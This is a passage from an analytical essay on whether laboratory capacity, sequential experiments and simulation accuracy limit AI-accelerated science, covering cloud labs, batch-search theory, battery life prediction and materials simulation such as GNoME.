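Here *S* is the average time the instrument needs for one order, and *u* is the share of the time it is busy. If *S* is two hours, an instrument that is busy half the time returns results after four hours on average. At 80% use the average is ten hours, and at 95% it is 40. If an AI system then placed just over 5% more orders, the queue would grow without limit.

A second identical instrument would cut the 40 hours to about 2.6. Fast turnaround therefore requires leaving instruments idle much of the time, which is expensive, and the lab would need a spare for every procedure that AI systems might suddenly request.

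### The record of four facilities

| Facility | Equipment or services | Published price | Published use | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerald Cloud Lab | Over 200 instrument models | About $24,000 a month for three threads (academic rate, 2022) | Individual customers' cases | Operating in Austin, Texas |
| Carnegie Mellon | Over 200 instruments planned | None | None | Open since 2024 |
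| Strateos | Drug screening and synthetic biology | $100,000 to over $500,000 per screen (2022) | None | Turned to building private labs in 2023 |
| Ginkgo Cloud Lab | Over 70 instruments | A quote for each protocol | The GPT-5 campaign | Open since March 2026 |

Emerald Cloud Lab's academic rate comes to $288,000 a year, and its largest subscriptions cost over $1 million. The company's *Publish Faster & Cheaper with a Cloud Lab* says a scientist can process 7,064 samples a year instead of 2,220 and get the first publishable data in 24 hours instead of three months. The company provides the underlying study only on request. Even on these figures, tripling the number of samples only halves the time to publish a paper, from about two years to one, presumably because much of the work on a paper happens outside the lab.

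Independent figures are scarce partly because of who the customers are. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that Emerald worked mainly for drug and biotechnology companies whose names it did not disclose. The lab still seems busy enough to need staff, since Built In's *Emerald Cloud Lab* lists a vacancy in Austin for a manager of the lab's round-the-clock operations.

Emerald Cloud Lab offers a wide range of experiments, but its *Transcend the LAB* lists synthetic and medicinal chemistry as "coming soon". Emerald can therefore speed up the testing of new molecules but cannot yet make them, which is the step Coley considers the main obstacle in drug discovery.

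Carnegie Mellon's lab is a copy of Emerald's, with some additional instruments. Carnegie Mellon University (2021) announced the $40 million project in September 2021 and expected to complete it in summer 2022, with room for more than 100 complex experiments at once. By January 2023, the expected completion date had slipped to autumn 2023, according to Tradeline's *Carnegie Mellon to Open First-Ever Academic Cloud Lab* (2023), which put the running costs at about $3.5 million a year. The university planned to keep 80% of the capacity for its own researchers and their collaborators and rent the rest to local start-ups.

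The lab opened in spring 2024. A talk from the university's libraries, *A new frontier of science* (2024), called the use of such labs in universities "largely an uncharted territory". Carnegie Mellon has since renamed the site the AI Science Foundry. The university's *Carnegie Mellon's AI Science Foundry Selected by NSF* describes a platform with more than 80 robotically controlled instruments across two cloud labs and lists areas of research it will support. It does not report how many experiments the lab has run in its first two years, or whether the lab has come near the sevenfold rise in productivity that Emerald projected.

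Strateos tried to sell access to shared robotic labs, but in 2023 it announced that it would concentrate on designing private cloud labs for drug companies, which it said wanted the labs on their own premises. Strateos had also operated a remote-controlled lab in San Diego for the drug company Eli Lilly. Fierce Biotech reported that four years after that lab's launch, Lilly sold most of it to Arctoris, a contract research company, which moved the equipment to Oxford. Arctoris (2024) says the purchase doubled the size of its lab, but it did not increase the total number of instruments in the world.

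Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) launched its public cloud lab on 2 March 2026. Customers describe a protocol in ordinary language, and an AI agent immediately checks whether the machines can run it and gives a price. This removes one delay, but Ginkgo has not said how long paying customers then wait for data. In a demonstration reported by Scientific American, people at a February conference suggested experiments, and visitors found dozens of experiments running that afternoon.

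Demand appears modest so far. The magazine reports that the service receives a handful of new inquiries a day, which may not lead to orders. Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) reported that its second-quarter revenue fell 48% to $20 million, mainly because it was cutting back its research programmes, so the fall is weak evidence about demand for the cloud lab. The range of services is still growing. In October, Araceli Biosciences (2026) announced that Ginkgo had added Araceli's cell-imaging instrument.

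### What the new money has bought so far

Governments and companies committed large sums to automated labs in 2025 and 2026, but the experiments have mostly yet to follow.

In December 2025 the US energy secretary opened a $47 million Ginkgo system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), according to Scientific American. The system is part of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to connect AI models with automated facilities and data from the national laboratories. PNNL's *Autonomy Accelerates Science on a National Scale* (2026), published three months later, mainly describes plans. At that point, robots were moving samples to a microscope, but researchers were still assembling a self-driving laboratory for separating critical minerals. The head of PNNL's synthetic biology team said his group was "working toward" having AI choose which samples to test and robots carry out the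 next experiment.

The US National Science Foundation has awarded $380 million over four years to 20 teams building a national network of programmable cloud labs, nearly four times the maximum of $100 million it originally offered. The Astera Institute, a philanthropy, is adding more than $20 million. The announcement reports no experiments, which is expected this early.

The awards average $19 million per team, less than half what Carnegie Mellon's lab cost to build, and some will expand existing labs. Carnegie Mellon will receive up to $20 million. A Senate bill described by TribLive would link six cloud labs into a network, which might spread the work more evenly but would not by itself add instruments.

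Private companies are also building automated labs. Chowdhry's *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo's New U.S. R&D Site* reports that the drug company Novo is buying an autonomous lab from Ginkgo for its new research site in Massachusetts. Lila Sciences, a start-up that combines AI models with its own automated labs, began selling access to its platform by October 2025, but Contrary Research's *Lila Sciences* notes that it had not named its partners. Lila also told Scientific American that it had developed an experimental cancer treatment, which engineers a patient's immune cells inside the body, at about 1% of the cost of the leading rival effort. The magazine treats this as a company case study because nobody outside Lila has confirmed the comparison.

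The largest figure for capacity comes from the drug company Recursion, whose robots in Salt Lake City can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week. For each experiment, the robots treat and photograph cells in one well of a 1,536-well plate, so 2.2 million experiments fill about 1,430 plates. Capacity can evidently grow this large when a lab repeats one standard procedure, but it is much harder to expand for researchers who need a different procedure each week.

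### Can capacity grow as fast as AI?

The full $400 million from the NSF and Astera could build about seven copies of Carnegie Mellon's lab and run them for four years, at $40 million each to build and $3.5 million a year to run. If each lab ran 100 experiments at once, as Carnegie Mellon planned, together they could run about 700. That would be a substantial gain for university research, but 700 AI agents running one experiment each would use all of that capacity.

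Money does not remove every delay, either. Emerald estimates that Pragma would have spent nearly $1 million and waited more than three months to have its own instruments delivered and set up by staff. Buildings can also limit growth. Emerald blamed a lack of suitable premises in the area when it cut 30 jobs and closed its San Francisco offices, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Digital biotech company cuts jobs, shuts down San Francisco offices*. Reagents can take weeks to obtain, as they did in the GPT-5 campaign. Trained staff are another constraint, and work on the first guidelines for teaching laboratory automation began only in 2026, according to Aupperlee's *Kangas To Co-Lead Development of Automated Science Educational Guidelines* (2026).

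A lab can expand capacity faster by running its existing instruments through nights and weekends, although it can make that gain only once. Standard designs should help for longer. Ginkgo builds its labs from carts that each hold an instrument and a robot arm, so a customer can add carts without redesigning the whole lab. If manufacturers produced such carts in large numbers, construction would become much less of an obstacle, but each cart would still need an instrument, supplies and maintenance.

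Laboratory capacity could grow rapidly and still fall far behind the number of experiments worth running. If the number of worthwhile experiments proposed by AI systems grew tenfold each year while laboratory capacity doubled, after three years there would be 1,000 times as many proposals but only eight times the capacity. A lab that could originally run every proposal could then run only one in 125. These growth rates are hypothetical, but any large gap between them would soon leave most proposals untested. The benefit of more AI would then depend on how well it chooses which experiments to run.

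Andrew Beam, Lila's chief technology officer, thinks that choosing what to test matters more than the capacity to test it. He told Scientific American that most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize are "not throughput-limited; they are intelligence-limited", because in biology they usually came from connecting areas that nobody had connected before. He may be right about how such ideas arise, but labs still have to test them, along with all the plausible connections that turn out to be wrong.

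### Could AI-directed people and robots fill the gap?

Defenders of fast progress argue that AI could ease the shortage of skilled staff by directing people who lack scientific training. Emerald's software already does something similar by telling technicians what to load and where. If an AI system could explain each step and spot mistakes through a camera, many more people could do laboratory work, and a company could hire them faster than it could train scientists. But on-screen instructions have not yet replaced practical skill. Arias and Taylor lost samples to mishandling even though Emerald trains its operators, and they call for better training.

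General-purpose robots would be a more radical solution. Most laboratory instruments have buttons, lids and racks designed for human hands, and the A-Lab's team once had to attach an artificial finger to a machine so that the lab's robots could start it. A robot that could use ordinary equipment would automate existing lab benches without anyone rebuilding them. Once one robot had learned a task, its maker could copy the software to the others in hours. Capacity would then depend largely on how fast factories could build robots, until the labs ran short of instruments and reagents.

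The robots in use today are much more specialised. They are good at moving liquids, carrying plates between fixed stations and repeating a known procedure overnight, and they can already save a lot of labour on stable, repetitive tasks. At Carnegie Mellon, the doctoral student Bingda Li gives a largely custom-built cell-culture machine a task on Friday afternoon and the analyses are finished by Monday morning, TribLive reports. At the Innovative Genomics Institute in California, a $1 million system that isolates microbes from the guts of cattle needs only one automation engineer and one microbiologist.

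Irregular work is still difficult for robots. Staff at Emerald weigh solids, prepare stock solutions and freeze-dry samples by hand, following scripts, because these tasks are awkward to automate. The A-Lab still needs human help after some jams. In the Labference simulations, even the best system sometimes dropped the weight it was moving. A mobile robot at PNNL was still learning to navigate in March 2026.

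Researchers are trying to shorten the time it takes to teach robots new tasks. Carnegie Mellon University's *Connecting Autonomous Laboratories to Speed Scientific Advancement* describes a Genesis Mission project in which AI agents will write the instructions for robots and instruments, then practise in a virtual copy of the lab before using the real one. If the project succeeds, engineers will no longer have to program each machine by hand, and a lab could switch between procedures much more easily. More robots would not, however, shorten the hours that cells need in an incubator.

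## Can parallel experiments replace experiments done in sequence?

Parallel experiments can replace many rounds of sequential ones when researchers are searching a known set of options. They help much less when researchers need the result of one experiment before they can design or physically prepare the next.

A project of 20 two-week steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before, takes 40 weeks. A laboratory with a thousand robots has a thousand times the throughput of a laboratory with one, but the project still takes 40 weeks because only one robot can work on it at a time. The other 999 robots could each run a similar project in the same 40 weeks.

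A project's length is its number of rounds multiplied by the cycle time, so the laboratory can finish sooner only by running fewer rounds or shortening each one. Running five rounds instead of 20 would take ten weeks, and running 20 rounds of two days each would take less than six weeks.

A longer cycle can still be worthwhile if each round provides much more information. *Accelerated Multi-Objective Alloy Discovery through Efficient Bayesian Methods* (2024) modelled a search among 1,000 alloys, in which testing one alloy took two weeks and testing a batch of 20 took six. Batching tripled the cycle time but raised throughput more than sixfold. The batched search found good alloys faster, partly because the one-at-a-time search often got stuck on alloys that were better than similar ones but not the best overall.

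### How many rounds a search needs

The result of one experiment cannot guide the choice of another in the same batch, so batches usually require more experiments than sequential testing to reach the same answer. Suppose an engineer wants to find the highest temperature a material survives, to the nearest degree, from 1,000 possible answers. Each test heats one sample to a chosen temperature. The engineer can halve the remaining range with each test by running them one at a time, or divide it into more pieces at once by testing several samples per round.

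| Rounds | Samples per round | Samples in total | Time at two weeks a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 20 weeks |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 10 weeks |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 6 weeks |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 4 weeks |
| 1 | 999 | 999 | 2 weeks |

Cutting the search from ten rounds to two takes 52 extra samples, while cutting it from two rounds to one takes another 937. A small amount of parallel capacity therefore gives most of the benefit, and even nearly a thousand robots make the search only ten times faster.

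Real searches usually involve several variables, which makes it harder to choose a good batch. If the software simply takes the conditions with the highest scores, it may pick near-copies of a single promising experiment, as *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* points out. One remedy is to choose the batch one condition at a time and lower the scores of conditions close to those already chosen.

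Mathematicians have proved how few rounds can be enough. Li and Scarlett (2021), in *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Few Batches*, measure a search by its regret. The regret of one experiment is the gap between its expected result and the best possible one, and the total regret adds up these gaps over all *T* experiments. Their method needs at most

⌈log₂ log₂ *T*⌉ + 1 batches

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With high probability, its total regret grows no faster than √(*T*γ), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here γ is the most information that *T* experiments could provide about the unknown function. For the two common types of Gaussian process they study, even a fully sequential method could do little better by this measure.

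For 1,000 experiments, the formula allows five batches, but the method uses four, of 32, 179, 424 and 365 experiments. For a million experiments, the formula allows six. Within each batch, the method tests the conditions whose results are most uncertain, then discards every condition that is very unlikely to be the best.

The theorem makes demanding assumptions: results vary smoothly with the conditions, as described by the model's similarity formula, measurement errors are independent, and the laboratory can test any condition at any time. Batches must also vary greatly in size, which is awkward for a laboratory with a fixed number of machines. If a search uses a few batches of equal size, the first one alone wastes a large share of the experiments. The theorem also describes only how fast regret grows with the number of experiments, so the loss from using batches can be noticeable at realistic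 sizes. In Li and Scarlett's simulations with 1,000 experiments, using fewer batches tended to increase regret, and a fully sequential method generally did best. A laboratory that cares only about its final recipe may lose less, because poor results along the way count towards regret even when they are informative.

In *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019), Gao, Han and colleagues studied a simpler setting, where the experimenter chooses repeatedly from a fixed list of options with noisy results. They proved that, over *T* trials, a number of batches proportional to log log *T* is enough to get close to the best worst-case regret, and that this many are necessary even if the experimenter can adjust the batch sizes along the way.

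Other problems are hard to speed up by batching. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, studied the problem of finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function that may have sharp creases. They showed that, with *n* variables, a method that runs for fewer than roughly *n*^(1/3) rounds is not guaranteed to converge faster than one that makes a single query per round, even if it makes a very large number of queries in each round. This is a worst-case result, and a typical chemical reaction may be much easier to optimize.

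Computational tests suggest that the loss from batching is often small. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that a protein search needed fewer rounds with larger batches, and only slightly more evaluations. In *AutoDiscovery* (2025), AI agents studying medical datasets ran 500 analyses in batches of five in about the same time as 100 in sequence, roughly eight hours, with no reported loss in the rate of surprising findings.

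### Designs that remove rounds

Factorial designs, which statisticians developed about a century ago, test combinations of changes. Suppose a chemist can include or leave out each of ten ingredients. Changing one ingredient per round takes ten rounds, but 1,024 robots could test all 1,024 possible mixtures in one round. The chemist could then estimate each ingredient's effect by comparing the 512 mixtures that contain it with the 512 that don't. The data would also show which ingredients work only in combination, which changing one ingredient at a time can miss. If such combined effects are small, 16 well-chosen mixtures are enough to estimate all ten separate effects.

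Pooled designs combine many tests in one sample. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a bacterium. A chemist could find it in ten rounds by testing a mixture of half the compounds, then a mixture of half the remaining candidates, and so on. Ten tests run at the same time can also find it. The chemist numbers the compounds from 1 to 1,000 in binary, which takes ten digits, and for each digit mixes all the compounds that have a 1 in that position. The mixtures that kill the bacterium show which digits of the active compound's number are 1, and the rest are 0.

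This saves nine rounds without extra tests because the chemist can mix the compounds in any way, whereas the engineer heating samples could only test whether the limit was above or below a given temperature. The method fails if two compounds are active, since their patterns overlap, or if mixing dilutes a compound too much. The chemist would then need more mixtures or another round. *Statistical two-round search for one excellent element* (2026) lists as an open question how much extra rounds would save in a related search problem.

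Biologists use pooling on a large scale in genetic screens. They switch off one gene in each of millions of cells, targeting different genes in different cells. They grow the cells together for two or three weeks, then sequence DNA from the survivors to see which changes became rarer or more common. One screen can cover all of the roughly 20,000 human genes that encode proteins. Testing every pair of genes is far harder because there are about 200 million pairs. The effect also has to show up in a cell's growth or in a marker that a machine can use to sort cells, so a screen of cells in a dish cannot be used to find which genes affect memory.

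A laboratory can also start the next step before it knows the result of the current one, by running a version of the next experiment for each possible result. If each step has two possible outcomes, covering two steps at once takes three experiments, counting the current one and both versions of the next. Covering *k* steps takes 2^*k* − 1 experiments. A thousand robots could therefore cover nine steps at a time and finish the 20-step project in three rounds, or six weeks. With ten possible outcomes per step, they could cover only three steps at a time, and the project would take 14 weeks. With a thousand possible outcomes per step, they could not cover even two steps at a time.

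Parallel experiments can replace sequential ones only if researchers can list the outcomes in advance and already have the materials for each. Often they need the physical product of one step, such as a mouse with a particular mutation, to begin the next. Computer scientists study chains of dependent steps as "pointer chasing", in which each entry read from a long list gives the position of the next entry to read. *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing, Machine-Checked in Lean 4* (2025) describes an earlier proof about chains that are short compared with the list, where a program reads entries in rounds and can read many at once in each round. With enough rounds, the program needs to read only as many entries as there are links in the chain, but with one round fewer, that number grows almost in proportion to the length of the list.

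### Early signals of slow outcomes

Early signals can shorten each round of experiments. Batteries are the best-studied example, because testing how long a battery lasts may take months or years of charging and discharging.

In *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation*, Severson, Attia and colleagues (2019) wore out 124 commercial lithium-ion cells, which lasted between 150 and 2,300 cycles. Their model predicted a cell's life from its first 100 cycles with an average error of 9.1%. A simpler model used only the first five cycles to sort cells into short-lived and long-lived groups, with a 4.9% error rate.

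The capacity of most cells had risen slightly by cycle 100, so it was a poor predictor of when they would fail. The way the voltage fell during discharge, and how that curve changed between cycles 10 and 100, was more useful. Severson and colleagues suggest this is because the cells have more negative electrode than they need, so early damage to it changes the voltage without reducing capacity. They propose that eventually too little electrode remains to hold the lithium, lithium metal builds up on its surface, and the capacity falls quickly.

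A year later, *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning* (Attia, Grover et al., 2020) used a similar model to look for the best way to charge a battery in ten minutes. The team had 224 charging protocols to compare and could test 48 cells at a time. Wearing out a cell took about 40 days, so testing every protocol three times would have taken 14 batches, or 560 days. Instead, they stopped each test after 100 cycles, about four days, and used the model to predict the cell's lifetime. Bayesian optimisation then used these predictions to select the next 48 tests. They finished in four batches, or 16 days.

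Early prediction made each round ten times shorter, while the choice of experiments cut the number of rounds by a factor of 3.5, so early prediction contributed more to the 35-fold saving. That saving is relative to testing everything three times, which is a weak baseline. The method was about 15 times faster than a random search that ran every cell until it wore out.

Attia and colleagues checked the outcome by wearing out 45 cells under nine of the protocols. The model had tended to overestimate lifetimes, probably because the cells had aged in storage, but it had ranked the protocols well. Cells charged with its top three protocols lasted 895 cycles on average, compared with 728 for protocols based on earlier research. The check took the full life of the cells. If it added about 40 days, the whole project took 56 days, still a tenth of 560 days. The model had also been trained on data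 from 41 cells that had already been worn out.

Newer work tries to predict the life of unfamiliar designs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, trained a system only on public data from small cylindrical cells and tested it on 123 large flat cells of eight types. The system used the first 50 cycles from about half of the prototypes to infer what was happening inside them and also to predict the lives of the rest. The average error was 7.2%. The team estimates that the evaluation would take 33 days instead of 1,333. Farasis Energy, a battery maker, funded the study and supplied the cells, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days' data* (2026).

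This is strong evidence that a few weeks of testing can replace years when new designs wear out in the same ways as older ones. The model could be wrong about a design that fails in a new way, and nobody would know until some cells had reached the end of their lives. Che, Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), in *Battery aging assessment*, still call reliable prediction of cycle life a central challenge. The difficulty is greater in medicine because many early tests predict patients' outcomes poorly.

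### Delays that remain

Some waits are part of the process under study. The table gives typical durations.

| Process | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| Gut bacteria divide, in ideal conditions | 20 minutes |
| Human cells in a dish divide | About a day |
| A mouse grows from conception to breeding age | 9 to 11 weeks |
| A large battery completes a full life test | Months to years |
| Rats complete a standard test for cancer-causing chemicals | Two years |
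| A laboratory mouse lives out its natural life | Two to three years |
| A study measures long-term outcomes in people | Years to decades |

Extra capacity shortens some of these waits a little. Growing a million human cells from one takes 20 doublings, or about 20 days. Starting with 1,000 cells halves the time, but a researcher who has edited the DNA of one cell and wants identical copies has to start with that cell.

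A larger trial can replace a longer one if the event being studied happens at a steady rate. If 1% of patients have a heart attack each year, there will be about 30 heart attacks in a three-year trial with 1,000 patients, or in a one-year trial with 3,000. But if a drug causes harm only after ten years of use, a one-year trial will miss it however many people take part.

Engineers can also speed up ageing, usually with heat. As a rule of thumb, many chemical reactions about double in speed with every 10 °C of warming, so a material might age eight times faster at 50 °C than at 20 °C. However, heat can change which reaction causes the damage. University of Michigan Engineering notes that in batteries, a chemical change that dominates at high temperatures may matter much less at lower ones.

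Drugs against ageing take the longest to test. Amodei thinks researchers may most need a reliable biological marker of ageing, so that they don't have to wait for people to die. He accepts that scientists could double the human lifespan within his forecast period of five to ten years without yet knowing it.

### Are major discoveries independent of one another?

Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in that period relies on parallel work across biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as gene editing, drives more than half of the field's progress. Some of these discoveries depend on earlier ones, but he thinks "many, perhaps most, are independent", so researchers could pursue many at once.

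He argues that talent limits their number more than laboratory time does, since the same few people often make several of them and many could have come years earlier. His main example is CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that became a tool for editing genes about 25 years after its discovery. The example is weaker than it looks, because part of that delay was spent waiting for data. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA in 1987 but did not know what it was for. They recognised it as an immune system in the mid-2000s, after they had sequenced enough viruses to see that bacteria had stored pieces of viral DNA between the repeats.

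Discoveries made around the same time can also be independent of each other and still depend on older ones. Gene editing, engineered immune cells and the use of light to control neurons developed largely separately, but all three rely on earlier methods of reading and copying DNA. A century of progress would include discoveries that need tools nobody has invented yet.

The forecast therefore depends on both the share of discoveries that are independent and the length of the longest chain. Suppose the next century would bring 100 major discoveries, each needing at least two years of experiments. If 90 are independent and the other ten form a chain, in which each depends on the one before, unlimited researchers and laboratories could make the 90 in as little as two years, but completing the chain would take at least 20. To fit all 100 into ten years, no chain could be longer than five discoveries.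 Nobody has measured how long such chains are. Amodei's claim seems plausible for most of the progress but much less certain for any particular cure, which may depend on a long chain of earlier discoveries.

Running a thousand drug design projects in parallel could produce many more drugs each year, but it would not make the 150-round project described earlier any faster. A patient waiting for one particular drug would wait about as long as before.

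Amodei makes a similar distinction when he explains why he expects a tenfold acceleration rather than a hundredfold one. He is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both would speed up progress at least a hundredfold, but one year leaves too little time to repeat experiments and build new equipment as often as he thinks necessary.

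## How far can simulation replace experiments on molecules and materials?

Simulation has already replaced many measurements of small molecules and perfect crystals. For most new drugs and materials, it can only rank the candidates, and a laboratory still has to make and test the best ones. The difference is due to simulation fidelity, which is how closely a computed result matches what the physical system would do.

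### The ladder of methods

Fidelity costs computing time, so researchers choose a method according to the size of the system and the accuracy they need.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Cost if the number of atoms doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum chemistry | Positions of the nuclei, number of electrons | A very accurate energy | About 128 times, for the standard accurate method |
| Density functional theory | The same | Energy, forces on the atoms, electron density | About 8 times, or 16 to 32 for more elaborate versions |
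| Learned interatomic potential | Elements and positions | Energy and forces | About 2 times |
| Molecular dynamics | Starting positions, temperature, forces from another method | The atoms' movements over time | As for the method that supplies the forces |

Quantum chemistry calculates the energy of the electrons, which determines whether a molecule holds together and how it reacts. An exact calculation is infeasible for large molecules. Ten electrons have 30 coordinates, so describing their joint behaviour on a coarse grid, with ten points per coordinate, would take 10³⁰ numbers. Even good approximations quickly become too slow as molecules get larger.

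Density functional theory (DFT) replaces the joint description with the density of electrons at each point in space, which takes only 1,000 numbers on the same grid. The theory is exact except for one term, the exchange-correlation functional. Nobody knows its true form, so chemists choose from hundreds of approximations.

A learned interatomic potential is a neural network, trained on DFT results, that predicts energy and forces without calculating anything about the electrons. It adds up a contribution from each atom that depends only on the atoms nearby, which makes it fast but can leave out interactions between distant atoms. *Errors that matter* (Kellner, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) used potentials that ignored atoms more than 4.5 ångströms away. Solid noble gases would not form in simulations with these potentials, because their atoms lie too far apart.

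Molecular dynamics calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms forward by a tiny time step, and repeats. Researchers can use the results to calculate properties such as density, melting point or the speed at which ions cross a battery material. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports that routine runs are limited to hundreds of atoms and hundreds of trillionths of a second when DFT supplies the forces. Learned potentials make much larger and longer runs practical.

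### Why 1 kcal/mol matters

Chemists usually measure these energies in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol) and call an error below 1 kcal/mol "chemical accuracy". That sounds small, but the strength with which a drug binds its target depends exponentially on the binding energy:

predicted strength / true strength = exp(error / *RT*)

At room temperature, *RT* (the gas constant times the absolute temperature) is 0.593 kcal/mol, so an error of 1 kcal/mol changes the predicted binding strength by a factor of exp(1/0.593), or 5.4. An error of 2 kcal/mol changes it by a factor of 29.

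The best simulations of drug binding typically err by about 1 kcal/mol, even for well-studied proteins. If one molecule binds ten times as strongly as another, their binding energies differ by 1.36 kcal/mol. A simulation with independent errors of about 1 kcal/mol in each prediction will rank the two correctly about 83% of the time. If one binds only twice as strongly, the figure falls to 61%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Simulation is useful for discarding weak candidates from a long list, but much less useful late in a project, when chemists are choosing between closely related molecules.

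Even unbiased software would produce the disappointing top-scoring designs that Coley describes, because a molecule can rank first through a favourable error as well as on merit. If the errors are as large as the real differences among the candidates, on average half of the winner's apparent advantage is error. Williams and colleagues' 94-hour run used a quick score of fit, which is a cruder estimate than a full binding simulation, so the run cannot replace five years of laboratory work.

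### A millisecond in half a trillion steps

Molecular dynamics also has a problem with time. Each step must be much shorter than the fastest vibration of the atoms. Kellner and colleagues used steps of 0.5 femtoseconds for water and 4 femtoseconds for heavy elements, where a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. At two femtoseconds a step, one millisecond takes:

10⁻³ / (2 × 10⁻¹⁵) = 5 × 10¹¹ steps

A computer that managed 1,000 steps a second would need almost 16 years to simulate a process that takes a millisecond in reality, so for slow changes the experiment can be far quicker than the simulation. More processors can shorten each step up to a point, or run many copies at once, but they can't remove the serial dependence between steps, because each step starts from the positions that the previous one produced. Researchers can use shortcuts that push a system towards rare events, but these methods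 usually require some idea beforehand of which event to look for.

### How accurate the methods are now

Better density functionals are bringing simulations closer to chemical accuracy, an error of about 1 kcal/mol. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Skala, a neural-network functional that Microsoft researchers trained on about 400,000 energy differences. They had computed nearly all of these with quantum-chemistry methods accurate to about 1 kcal/mol against experiment. Skala's current version has a weighted average error of 2.8 kcal/mol on a standard set of chemical problems. That is lower than the error of the leading functionals in a class that needs more computation, but still nearly three times the target. The set also covers mostly main-group elements, not the transition metals found in many catalysts.

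Simulations of solids have other errors. Most large materials databases rely on an older functional called PBE. For a set of simple solids, Kellner and colleagues report that PBE's typical error against experiment is 0.26 electronvolts (eV) per atom, or about 6 kcal/mol, in the energy holding the solid together, and 0.08 ångströms in the length of the crystal's repeating unit. For a unit of 4.5 ångströms, that length error is 1.8%, which makes the density wrong by about 5%. PBE tends to make crystals too large, so averaging over more calculations does not remove the error. A potential trained on a newer functional reduced the length error to 0.03 ångströms.

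Learned potentials inherit the faults of the DFT they train on, and the usual rankings don't show this. *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (2026) points out that public leaderboards mostly score potentials on agreement with a DFT database, although DFT databases also disagree with one another. The best potentials do very well by that standard. One model in *ILMlip* (2026) scores 0.895 out of 1 at identifying which crystals are stable according to DFT. Another model's simulated melting points were off by 58 °C on average for seven metals and salts. The models are less accurate for heat conduction, especially the smaller ones.

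Potentials look less accurate when their results are compared with measurements. *UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) tested six potentials on about 1,500 minerals. Two failed on more than 85% of the minerals, and low errors at the start of a run did not rule out problems later. Another, Orb, completed every simulation, but its predictions of how the minerals resist deformation were off by more than 80%. Two newer models trained on far more data were stable, but their densities were off by 5.3% and 6.9%, and practical work needs them to be within 2% to 3%. Errors were typically two to three times larger for minerals in which different elements share the same positions.

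A laboratory can still use simulations that make errors if it knows which predictions are likely to be wrong. Kellner and colleagues combined five potentials, each trained on a different functional or version of one, and used experimental data to calibrate the uncertainty of the combined predictions. They then simulated 21 liquids not used in the calibration. Density errors ranged from very small to more than 10%, and the estimated uncertainty was generally larger where the error was larger. Some apparent errors in the predicted arrangement of atoms were probably due to faulty measurements.

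### GNoME and its 381,000 crystals

The largest test of simulation as a source of new materials is GNoME, a Google DeepMind project. Merchant and colleagues generated more than a billion candidate crystals, partly by swapping elements in known ones. Neural networks estimated their energies, DFT checked the most promising candidates, and the results trained the networks for the next round. A self-driving laboratory runs the same loop with robots in place of DFT. Over six rounds, the share of selected structures that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80%.

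Here a crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy at absolute zero. Chemists say such a crystal lies on the convex hull. For example, an invented compound AB has an energy of −1.00 eV per atom, and its competitors A₃B and AB₃ have energies of −0.90 and −1.04. An equal mixture of A₃B and AB₃ contains as much A as B and averages −0.97, so AB is stable by 0.03 eV, or 30 millielectronvolts (meV), per atom. If somebody later finds a form of AB₃ at −1.12, the mixture drops to −1.01 and AB is no longer stable.

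GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to those in earlier databases. When the team also compared the new structures with one another, 381,000 remained stable. This raised the number of computed stable crystals from 48,000 to 421,000. Google DeepMind (2023) announced that outside laboratories had independently made 736 of the new structures.

The 736 are about 0.2% of the 381,000, but this is not a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the others. They do show that the method can find real compounds. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025), a later comparison with a database of known crystals, identified seventeen that chemists had made recently. The 80% figure measures how often DFT agreed with the neural networks, not how often chemists succeeded in making the compounds. That level of agreement saves a great deal of computing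 time, but whether it saves laboratory time depends on how well a prediction of "stable" indicates that a compound can be made.

### Stable does not mean makeable, new or useful

Temperature is one reason a crystal that is stable at absolute zero may never form. Only energy matters there, but the heat of a furnace favours the kind of disorder that misled the A-Lab. If two elements share a set of positions equally and at random, the disorder lowers the free energy by *kT* ln 2 per position, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C that is 76 meV. If half the atoms in the crystal sit on such positions, a disordered form can be more stable than the ordered one even when its energy is more than 30 meV per atom higher.

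Stability calculations can also wrongly rule out materials that exist. Diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, yet it lasts indefinitely because its atoms cannot easily rearrange. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025) notes that one major database lists 21 forms of silica very close to the hull, but cristobalite, a common natural form, is not among them.

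In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at Santa Barbara, asked whether GNoME's predictions were credible, new and useful. They looked through the first 250 entries in one part of the collection, then drew ten more at random from the full list and matched all ten to known structures. Many predictions put nearly identical elements, such as zirconium and hafnium, on separate positions, although they would almost certainly mix in a real sample. This false ordering also skews the symmetry of the structures across the whole list. The four most common symmetry types, which cover about 34% of the entries, all lack a centre of symmetry, whereas only one of the 24 most common types among known crystals lacks one.

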